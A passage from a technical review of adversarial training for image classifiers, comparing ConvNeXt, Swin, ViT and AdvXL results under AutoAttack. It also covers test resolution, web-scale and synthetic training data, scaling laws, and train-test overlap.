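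They present the three-step ConvNeXt-B as the most robust ℓ∞ model at this resolution, but its lead over Swin-B is only 0.12 points, or 6 images. The difference in compute is more meaningful, since the two-step ConvNeXt-B matched Swin-B with 750 units of adversarial training instead of 1,200. ConvNeXt-B still uses considerably less compute after adding the 50 extra epochs of normal training for its ConvStem, provided the compute used to train the public starting weights is not counted.

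The longer schedule added about 2 points for each architecture. The ConvNeXt-B trained for 50 epochs reached 54.4%, slightly more than the 53.5% of DeepMind's ViT-B after 300 epochs.

### Testing at 256 or 288 pixels

Singh and colleagues improved robust accuracy further, without more training, by testing on larger images than the networks were trained on. ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem rose from 56.1% at 224×224 pixels to 57.3% at 256×256. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S with ConvStem did best at 288×288, where they gained 1.3 and 1.2 points. A ConvNeXt accepts larger images without modification, but a ViT adds a learned position vector to each token, so Singh and colleagues interpolated these vectors to fit the larger grid.

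This result is surprising because larger images give the attacker more values to change. A 256×256 image has 31% more color values than a 224×224 one, and under an ℓ∞ limit each value can still move by the full 4/255. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) studied this disadvantage in a simpler setting, using classifiers that only distinguished dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs. They were about 99% accurate and became more vulnerable as the resolution increased. Larger images could hardly help them because they had almost no clean accuracy left to gain.

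On the full 1,000 classes, larger test images do improve clean accuracy. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, traced this to the usual random crops. Training cuts out a random part of each photograph and enlarges it to 224 pixels, while testing uses most of the photograph. Objects therefore tend to look smaller in testing than in training. For a square photograph, the ratio of the two sizes is

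$$\frac{\text{size in testing}}{\text{size in training}}=\frac{\sigma R}{C}$$

where C is the width of the enlarged training crop, usually 224 pixels, and R is the width of the test photograph before the central crop, usually 256. The square of σ is the share of the photograph's area that the random crop covers, which varies from about 8% to 100%. If a crop covers a quarter of the area, σ is 0.5, and the object looks only 0.57 times as large in testing as it did in training.

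On average, the ratio is about 0.80. Enlarging the test images 1/0.80 = 1.25 times, from 224 to 280 pixels, corrects the mismatch and comes close to the sizes that worked best for Singh and colleagues. A normally trained ResNet-50 followed the same pattern, with 77.0% clean accuracy at 224 pixels, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Very large images lower accuracy because they change the statistics of the activations that reach the last layers. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation on adversarially trained networks, but they also trained on random crops.

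Robust accuracy rises as long as clean accuracy increases by more than the accuracy lost to the attack does. The table shows both for the two-step ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, where "Lost" is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test resolution | Clean (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) | Lost at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Lost at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 19.8 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
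| 256 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 19.6 | 31.0 | 45.9 |
| 288 | 77.7 | 57.2 | 20.5 | 29.8 | 47.9 |
| 320 | 77.2 | 56.6 | 20.6 | 27.9 | 49.3 |

Increasing the image resolution from 224 to 288 pixels raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.7 points more than it did at 224 pixels, so robust accuracy still rose. At 8/255, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more, so robust accuracy fell. Increasing the resolution to 256 pixels instead slightly improved robust accuracy at 8/255.

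Singh and colleagues note in their conference slides that networks with a ConvStem lose less accuracy at very high resolutions than those with a PatchStem.

The effect of image size is harder to judge under ℓ2 attacks, because a fixed ℓ2 budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image. Singh and colleagues therefore increased the budget in proportion to the image's width, from 2 at 224 pixels to about 2.3 at 256. With that adjustment, larger images improved ℓ2 robustness only marginally.

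### Fine-tuning to a budget of 8/255

Debenedetti and colleagues trained their 8/255 networks from random weights for 110 epochs. Singh and colleagues started from networks already robust at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255, with heavy augmentation and a peak learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the earlier value. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean | AutoAttack |
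|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | from random weights | 54.9 | 19.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | from random weights | 63.5 | 25.0 |
| XCiT-L12 | from random weights | 69.2 | 28.7 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 25 epochs of fine-tuning | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 25 epochs of fine-tuning | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 25 epochs of fine-tuning | 71.7 | 33.2 |

ConvNeXt-B improved on the previous best result by 4.5 points, and even ConvNeXt-T did better than XCiT-L12, which has more than three times as many parameters. ConvNeXt-B was fine-tuned from the 50-epoch version, so its two stages of adversarial training took 225 units of compute, compared with 330 for XCiT-L12.

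Much of this lead probably existed before the fine-tuning. The ConvNeXt-B that trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 scored 30.4% at 8/255 with no training at the larger budget, 1.7 points above XCiT-L12. Fine-tuning raised that score by 2.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The results show that fine-tuning is effective and takes little compute. They don't show whether it produces a more robust network than a full run at 8/255 would, because Singh and colleagues did not train a ConvNeXt-B at that budget from the beginning.

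## AdvXL: a billion parameters and a billion web images

Swin-L, the most robust network of Liu and colleagues, has about 200 million parameters and was adversarially trained on only the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. In 2024, four researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained a ViT with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. Their paper, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for Swin-L on the same *RobustBench* images. One of the four, Cihang Xie, had led the feature-denoising work of 2018.

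AdvXL addresses two problems. Adversarial training on a billion images takes too much compute at 224 pixels with three attack steps, and web images come with captions instead of class labels.

### Small images first, full-size images later

AdvXL first pre-trains the model for a long time on small images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then fine-tunes it briefly on 224×224-pixel images with PGD-3.

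Small images save compute because a ViT's work depends on the number of tokens:

$$\text{tokens}=\left(\frac{\text{image width}}{\text{patch width}}\right)^2$$

The number after the slash in a name such as ViT-g/14 is the patch width in pixels. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens and an 84-pixel image gives 6 × 6 = 36, so each pass over the smaller image takes about a seventh of the computation. Also using two attack steps instead of three reduces the total computation per image to about a tenth.

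The group tested these choices on a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. By default, it pre-trained the model for 200 epochs on 112-pixel images with one attack step of 4/255 and heavy augmentation (RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix). It measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 4/255.

They compared three ways to reduce the number of tokens in pre-training. Random masking drops randomly chosen patches, block masking keeps one large connected block, and resizing shrinks the whole image. All the networks in the table were also fine-tuned on full-size images, but the compute column covers only pre-training.

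| Pre-training images | Compute | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Random masking of 50% | 0.5 | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| Block masking of 50% | 0.5 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Resizing to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Random masking of 75% | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| Block masking of 75% | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Resizing to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
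| Resizing to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |

At a quarter of the compute, resizing lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points, block masking by 5.2 and random masking by 8.0. The group suggests that resizing works best because it loses the least information. Resizing to 96 pixels, which gives a ViT-B/16 only 36 tokens per image, lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The largest AdvXL models also pre-trained on 36 tokens per image. Their much longer training may have made up for the drop in accuracy, but the group did not test them with more tokens.

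The number of attack steps mattered in fine-tuning but not in pre-training. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, both in percent.

| Stage in which the attack varied | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (then PGD-3) | 73.0 / 52.5 | 72.1 / 52.6 | 71.8 / 52.5 |
| Fine-tuning (after one-step pre-training) | 75.0 / 50.6 | 73.2 / 52.3 | 73.0 / 52.5 |

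Using three attack steps instead of one in pre-training doubled its compute, left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The group therefore made one step the default. But they measured robustness in these comparisons only with PGD, and a short PGD attack had failed to reveal the weakness of the XCiT-L12 trained with a single step. Fine-tuning with PGD-3 makes the same failure less likely here, but AutoAttack would have been a better test.

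Without fine-tuning, the network pre-trained on 112-pixel images had 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 73.0% and 52.5%. Fine-tuning with a single attack step already reached 50.6% robust accuracy, so most of the gain in robustness came from training on full-size images. The group reports that using the same compute for longer pre-training worked much worse, but gives no figures.

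On ImageNet alone, the two-stage recipe saves compute but does not produce an unusually robust network. Training its ViT-B took about 220 units of compute, counting a 112-pixel pass as a quarter of a full-resolution pass, compared with 900 for DeepMind's ViT-B. But DeepMind's network reached 56.2% accuracy under a longer, 40-step PGD attack.

### Captions in place of class labels

An ordinary classifier stores a weight vector for each class and predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's features. Web images come with text instead of class labels, so AdvXL converts each image's text into a vector with a text encoder trained as in CLIP, and uses that vector in place of the class weights.

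The loss is contrastive, meaning that each image has to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and each caption its own image. For n pairs, with hᴵ as the image vectors and hᵀ as the caption vectors, all scaled to unit length, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{\exp(h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau)}\right)$$

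The learned constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs, one of a dog and one of a bridge, and τ is 0.05. The dog image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the bridge caption. The second term then gives the dog caption a probability of 88%. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.26 reduces this probability to 40% and raises the dog image's part of the loss from 0.13 to 0.91.

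This loss replaces cross-entropy in the usual min-max objective, and training updates only the image encoder. The frozen text encoder supplies caption vectors as fixed targets and adds little computation. Its size made almost no difference to a ViT-L trained on web data, which had between 62.2% and 62.3% robust accuracy with a base, large or huge text encoder.

The web data came from two public collections of image-caption pairs. LAION-400M has 400 million pairs, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion, which its creators selected from a pool of 12.8 billion. After pre-training on either collection, the network still went through adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet's labeled images.

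The group concentrated on plain ViTs, partly because ConvNeXt lost its early lead over ViT at larger scale. Swin did not work with small images because a 112-pixel input shrinks to a 3×3 map by Swin's last stage, smaller than its 7×7 attention window.

### Model size, data and training length

The next table shows how robustness grew with scale. H stands for huge, the size above L. Pre-training used two attack steps for the ViT-Hs and one for the other networks. Every network was then fine-tuned on 38.4 million full-size samples, which equals 30 epochs of ImageNet, although the paper's description of its default settings says 20. Accuracy under attack is again measured with 20-step PGD, and compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

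| Network | Pre-training data | Samples and image size | Compute | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million at 112 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million at 112 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million at 112 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million at 112 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million at 112 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
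| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million at 84 | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion at 112 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion at 84 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Only three comparisons in the table change a single factor. Replacing ViT-B with ViT-L on ImageNet raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points (the paper's text says 1.8). Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, at the same number of samples, added another 1.4 points for ViT-L. Roughly tripling the samples from ImageNet-21K added 2.2 more.

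The gain from ImageNet-21K seems to conflict with earlier results. Liu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found no lasting benefit from starting with weights trained on that dataset. They used weights from normal training, while AdvXL's pre-training was adversarial, which may explain the difference, although the ViT-L is also much larger than the Swin-B of Liu and colleagues.

The ViT-H rows are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, the ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than the ViT-L, with more than three times the compute. It also used smaller patches and a second attack step, so size wasn't the only difference. On ImageNet-21K, its lead grew to 2.2 points, and the group concludes that larger models need larger datasets. But both networks also trained on three times as many samples there, so the ViT-H may have needed more training instead.

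The ViT-L gained 3.9 points when it moved from 789 million samples of ImageNet-21K to 2.56 billion of LAION-400M. The move also replaced labels with captions and more than tripled the length of training. The ViT-H gained 7.7 points from DataComp-1B, with 6.5 times as many samples as before. No network trained on ImageNet-21K for that long, so the table cannot separate the effect of new images from that of more training.

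More training on the same images probably wouldn't have had the same effect. The ViT-L's pre-training used each ImageNet image about 200 times. The longer ImageNet-21K run used each image about 60 times, the LAION run about 6 and the DataComp run about 4. The group reports diminishing gains from training the ViT-L longer on ImageNet, again without figures. They also saw no sign of saturation after 5.12 billion samples, but they list only one training length for DataComp-1B, so their results can't show where the gains would level off.

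### Results under AutoAttack

For the final models, the group added a ViT-g/14 (g for giant) and a second fine-tuning stage on 336-pixel images. The table compares them with the best earlier networks the paper lists, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. Accuracy is in percent on the *RobustBench* images, at the usual budgets in all three norms.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
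| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Same network, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 78.9 | 59.6 | not listed | not listed |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The ViT-g beat Swin-L by 11.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, a lead far outside the sampling error, and by 5.0 points on clean images. Attacks lowered its accuracy by 12.9 points, compared with 19.3 for Swin-L. The ViT-g beat the ViT-H by 1.2 points, or 60 images, using about 1.6 times the compute. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* later reached 71.54% with synthetic images as the extra data.

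Both AdvXL models are also much more robust to the unseen ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but image size exaggerates this advantage. The last training stage used 336-pixel images, so the group presumably tested at that size too. If an attack spreads its change evenly, the fixed ℓ2 budget allows two-thirds as much change per color value as at 224 pixels, and the ℓ1 budget less than half as much. The ConvNeXt-L gained 9.2 points under ℓ2 attacks just from being tested on larger images.

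The paper's reported gains of 14.2 points in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1 mostly avoid this problem, because they are measured against the 320-pixel ConvNeXt-L as the previous best. But the comparison omits the ViT-B with ConvStem that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs. That ViT-B reached 56.3% in ℓ2 and 32.1% in ℓ1 at 224 pixels, where the same budgets are harder to withstand. Testing the ViT-g with budgets scaled to its image size would show how much of its lead over the ViT-B remains.

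### Compute, and the size of ViT-H

Training the ViT-g took 63.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 12 times Swin-L's 5.3 × 10¹⁹. The table breaks down the run in the units used for the earlier recipes, weighting each pass by its token count relative to that of a 224-pixel image.

| Stage | Samples | Image size | Tokens | Attack steps | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.12 billion | 84 | 36 | 2 | 1,690 |
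| First fine-tuning | 38.4 million | 224 | 256 | 3 | 120 |
| Second fine-tuning | 6.4 million | 336 | 576 | 3 | 45 |

The total of about 1,850 units is 1.5 times Swin-L's 1,200. Most of the twelvefold increase in computation comes from the network, since one full-size pass through the ViT-g takes nearly eight times as much computation as one through Swin-L. The total excludes the text encoder's earlier training.

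According to the paper, the same run at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute. This estimate fits a run entirely on 336-pixel images with PGD-3. At 224 pixels, the factor would be closer to nine.

The paper gives the ViT-H 304 million parameters, which must be a misprint. The ViT-H and ViT-g trained on the same schedule with the same patch size, so their compute should be roughly proportional to their size. The ViT-H used 39.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and the ViT-g, which has 1,013 million parameters, used 63.4 × 10¹⁹, so the ViT-H should have about 630 million parameters. The printed figure fits the ViT-L, which took 3.4 times the compute of the 87-million-parameter ViT-B on an identical schedule. The misprint makes the ViT-H, with which AdvXL beat Swin-L by 10 points, seem only 1.5 times as large as Swin-L, when it is about three times as large.

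### Overlap with the test images

Web image datasets can contain copies of test images. The AdvXL group reports no check for this, but two studies of the datasets suggest that copies had little effect.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for near-duplicates of ImageNet's validation images, including copies with small shifts or crops. They found near-duplicates of 0.14% of the validation images, or about 7 in a sample of 5,000. ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of them. Every network in the comparison trained on that set, so the web data added little to the overlap they all already had.

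The record-setting models used DataComp-1B instead. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) report removing near-duplicates of their test images, including ImageNet's, before selecting the dataset. Their detector flagged about 3% of the downloaded images. On a benchmark of altered copies, it found 80% of the true matches, so some copies probably remain.

A subtler overlap is more likely to matter, because Gadre and colleagues chose DataComp-1B partly for its resemblance to ImageNet. They sorted the web images into 100,000 groups by visual content and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. From those groups, they kept only images that were also among the 30% whose captions matched best. With normal training, a CLIP ViT-L/14 reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet from the unfiltered pool, 76.4% with the caption filter alone and 79.2% with both filters.

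Such resemblance affects accuracy. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the web images most similar to ImageNet's validation images, CLIP's accuracy on the validation images fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random. Similar images are legitimate training data, not leaked test data, but their presence means that DataComp-1B is more than a large random sample of the web. AdvXL's gains from DataComp-1B may come as much from how its images were selected as from how many there are. The AdvXL group never trained the same network separately on LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, which would have helped distinguish these effects.

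### Web-scale training without ImageNet labels

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, skipped fine-tuning on ImageNet. They trained a ViT-H/14 adversarially on DataComp-1B, again with a frozen text encoder, using an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. They trained first on 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels with two attack steps, then on 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps, and finally on 128 million at 336 pixels with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod.

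The network, ΔCLIP, uses zero-shot classification, comparing an image with a short text for each of the 1,000 classes and choosing the closest. It reached 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. The robust figure comes from two 100-step APGD attacks on 1,000 images, a weaker test than full AutoAttack. It is 11 points below the figure for AdvXL's ViT-g, a gap that reflects the different tests as well as ΔCLIP's smaller size and lack of fine-tuning.

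Other groups had made already trained CLIP models robust with short adversarial fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) extends this approach to web images and captions, at the smaller budget of 1/255. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best of the older models was TeCoA, a CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels at 4/255. It had nearly the same clean accuracy as ΔCLIP, 74.9%, but only 42.5% robust accuracy. ΔCLIP is a larger network and uses larger images, so the 17.5-point difference in robust accuracy is not due to adversarial pre-training alone.

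## Synthetic images as extra training data

Extra training images can come from the web, as in AdvXL, or from a generative model. On CIFAR-10, generated images have helped raise robust accuracy from about 57% to 75%. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call them arguably the most effective remedy so far for overfitting in adversarial training. On ImageNet, one group has used them to reach 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a smaller experiment suggests much weaker gains.

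### Why robustness takes more data

A classifier can learn to recognize clean images from far fewer examples than it needs to resist attacks on them. Suppose each of the 150,528 color values in a 224×224 image averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these values, and it estimates each weight by averaging the corresponding color value over its training images, with the sign reversed for the second class.

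After a single training image, the weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the weighted inputs, so it gets more than 99.9% of clean images right. An attacker who shifts every input value by 0.05 can choose the directions so that the effects all add up. The output then moves by 0.05 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and robust accuracy is zero. It takes about 25 training images to make the weights accurate enough for robust accuracy above 95%.

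In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues note that the data needed for robust training grows polynomially with the number of inputs. They illustrate the data shortage with CIFAR-10, where the best network at the time reached 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255 with extra images from the web and 57.14% without them.

### Labeled images from a generator

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. Gowal and colleagues used one to enlarge the training set as follows:

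1. Train the generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate a large set of new images and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Train the robust classifier on real and generated images together.

The objective weights the two kinds of image by a factor α:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,f_{\text{NR}}(x))\Big]$$

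Here 𝒟 is the real training set, 𝒟̂ is the distribution of generated images, and f_NR is the non-robust classifier. This raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 66.10%, slightly above the best result with extra real images.

Generated images can help even though the generator learned only from the classifier's own training set. The ordinary classifier is accurate on many images outside that set, so the robust classifier can learn from its predictions on the generated images. Gowal and colleagues argue that the new images need to be diverse and to complement the real ones, whereas crops and distortions stay close to the originals. They tested this with very blurry images drawn from a simple Gaussian fit to each class. A mix of 80% real images and 20% blurry ones still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

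Generated images have been less dependable in ordinary training. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) describes earlier work in which adding more than 4.8 million synthetic images made a normally trained ResNet-50 do worse on ImageNet than training on real images alone. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety in the images. With its own more varied synthetic set, accuracy kept improving as the set grew to six times the size of ImageNet.

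### The CIFAR-10 scaling study

Later groups used better generators, larger networks and longer training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), measured how these factors trade off in wide ResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), replaced the ResNets with ViTs. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255. The numbers in a name such as WRN-70-16 are a wide ResNet's depth and width multiplier.

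| Network | Generated images (millions) | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 100 | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| WRN-70-16, better generator | 50 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 | 10,000 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ViT-B/2, Wu and colleagues | 50 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 50 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
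| ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 50 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The second row beat the first by 4.6 points with half as many images, so quality matters as well as quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They trained wide ResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from seven generator settings, and fitted the test loss under attack with

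$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B′ and E′ depend on the FID. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. It came to 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, and to 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

Under the fitted law, N and D should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the WRN-70-16 with 50 million images was too large for its training set. A WRN-82-8 with less than a third of the parameters reached 71.59% with the same compute. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, so real images are not essential in the final stage.

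The law also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the attack had hidden the original object or turned it into something else. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted limit, but the limit is a long extrapolation from networks with robust accuracy below 74%, and the human study is very small. Both also concern 32×32 images at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how often invalid images occur on ImageNet and whether the scaling results hold for ViTs there.

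### Vision transformers with enough data

Wu and colleagues observed that transformers led the ImageNet leaderboard while wide ResNets led on CIFAR-10, and suspected that CIFAR-10's small size was the reason. Their test of different mixtures supports this. They trained a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs and attacked it with 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images in training (%) | Clean (%) | 40-step PGD (%) |
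|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 10 | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| 50 | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 80 | 94.2 | 73.5 |
| 90 | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Adding generated images to the training data improved the result by 17 points, and the network did almost as well when trained without real images. Wu and colleagues got the best result with 90% generated images. They take this as evidence that ViTs need more data than wide ResNets, for which earlier work had found 80% best. But the results at 80% and 90% differ here by only 25 test images, too few to support that conclusion.

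The ViT-L/2 beat the wide ResNets at both training lengths in the earlier table, by 1.5 points after 2,000 epochs and 1.3 after 10,000, even though it trained on fewer and slightly worse generated images in the longer comparison. The optimizer was critical for the transformer. A ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion, which updates each weight by the sign of its averaged gradient, but only 75.06% with SGD. Lion raised a wide ResNet's robust accuracy by just 0.1 points, so it does not explain the transformers' lead.

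### The 71.54% result on ImageNet

Fifty million generated images is 1,000 for every real CIFAR-10 training image. Matching that ratio on ImageNet would take about 1.3 billion images, roughly the size of the web collection that AdvXL used. Those images would also have to cover 1,000 classes at a much higher resolution.

Juntao Wu and Ke Wang, who had worked on the CIFAR-10 transformers, applied the approach to ImageNet with three other researchers in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They write that earlier attempts with synthetic data had brought limited improvements. They studied the effects of more synthetic images, larger networks and different training strategies. They found that the loss oscillated during training, which led to adversarial overfitting, and they developed strategies to reduce it. Their method reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared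 with the 71.0% that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports for a ViT-g trained on web images.

The group credits both the synthetic data and the larger networks, so the score alone does not measure what the generated images contributed.

Generated images can also give a classifier indirect access to extra real data if the generator was trained on it. Gowal and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by training their generator only on the original training set. On Tiny ImageNet, generated images raised a wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 21.6% to 26.7%, but that generator had been trained on full ImageNet, which has more images and five times as many classes. A generator trained on web images would likewise pass some of what it learned to an ImageNet classifier, so the resulting robust accuracy belongs with results that use web data, even if the classifier itself never trained on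 a web image.

### Four million images for base-size networks

Huang and colleagues tested synthetic data on ImageNet with smaller networks. They used a diffusion model called LightningDiT to generate 4 million images at 256×256 pixels, about three for each real training image. Their classifiers started from DINOv3, a family of networks pre-trained without labels on a very large image collection, so these runs also used outside data.

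They used the diffusion model in a second way too. Its internal features already carry useful information about an image's content, so they trained the classifier to match them:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_{\hat x}),\,h^{\text{DR}}_{x_t}\big)$$

ℒ_AT is the adversarial training loss, and λ is 1.2. A small trainable network g maps h_x̂, the classifier's features for the attacked image, into the diffusion model's feature space. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between g's output and the features that the frozen diffusion model computes for the unattacked image with a little random noise added. The diffusion model is used only in training, so it doesn't slow down the finished classifier.

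The table compares the results at 4/255 with those of two networks that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs on ImageNet alone. Accuracy is in percent.

| Network | Extra training signal | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Generated images | 74.5 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Generated images and feature matching | 76.0 | 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | None | 75.9 | 56.1 |
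| ViT-B | Generated images | 74.6 | 54.6 |
| ViT-B | Generated images and feature matching | 76.9 | 55.2 |
| ViT-B with ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | None | 76.3 | 54.7 |

Neither network whose only extra data was generated images was more robust than its counterpart trained only on ImageNet. The compared networks also differ in input layers, schedules and starting weights, which could hide a modest benefit, but one as large as on CIFAR-10 would probably still show. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained with 1 million generated images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, 8 points more than a deeper WRN-34-10 trained without them. ImageNet has 25 times as many real images as CIFAR-10, so there may be less overfitting for generated images to reduce. Three generated images per real one may also be too few, and a larger network might make better use of them.

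Feature matching raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.5 for ConvNeXt-B, and by 0.5 and 2.3 for ViT-B. On CIFAR-10 it added 2.0 points without generated images and about 0.8 with 1 million of them, much less than the images themselves added. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.12% to 62.62%, below the result without matching. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to produce features that learning to classify noisy images does not.

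They also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, and cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. In their analysis, networks trained on generated images needed fewer independent directions in feature space to classify well. The scaling study is stronger evidence that quality matters, because it varied the FID across many otherwise similar runs. But quality and ease of classification may change together, and the study did not separate them.

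### Similarity to the test images

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated images inflate benchmark scores because some of them closely resemble the test images. They compared images by their features instead of by raw pixels and report that the synthetic sets were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training data was. They also report that the test images that gained most in robustness had the highest similarity scores, and that training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

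Pan and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the large number of generated images. Suppose each new image has a one-in-a-million chance of being very close to a given test image. A set of 50,000 images then has about a 5% chance of containing one that close, while a set of 50 million contains about 50. This happens even if the generator was not trained on the test image.

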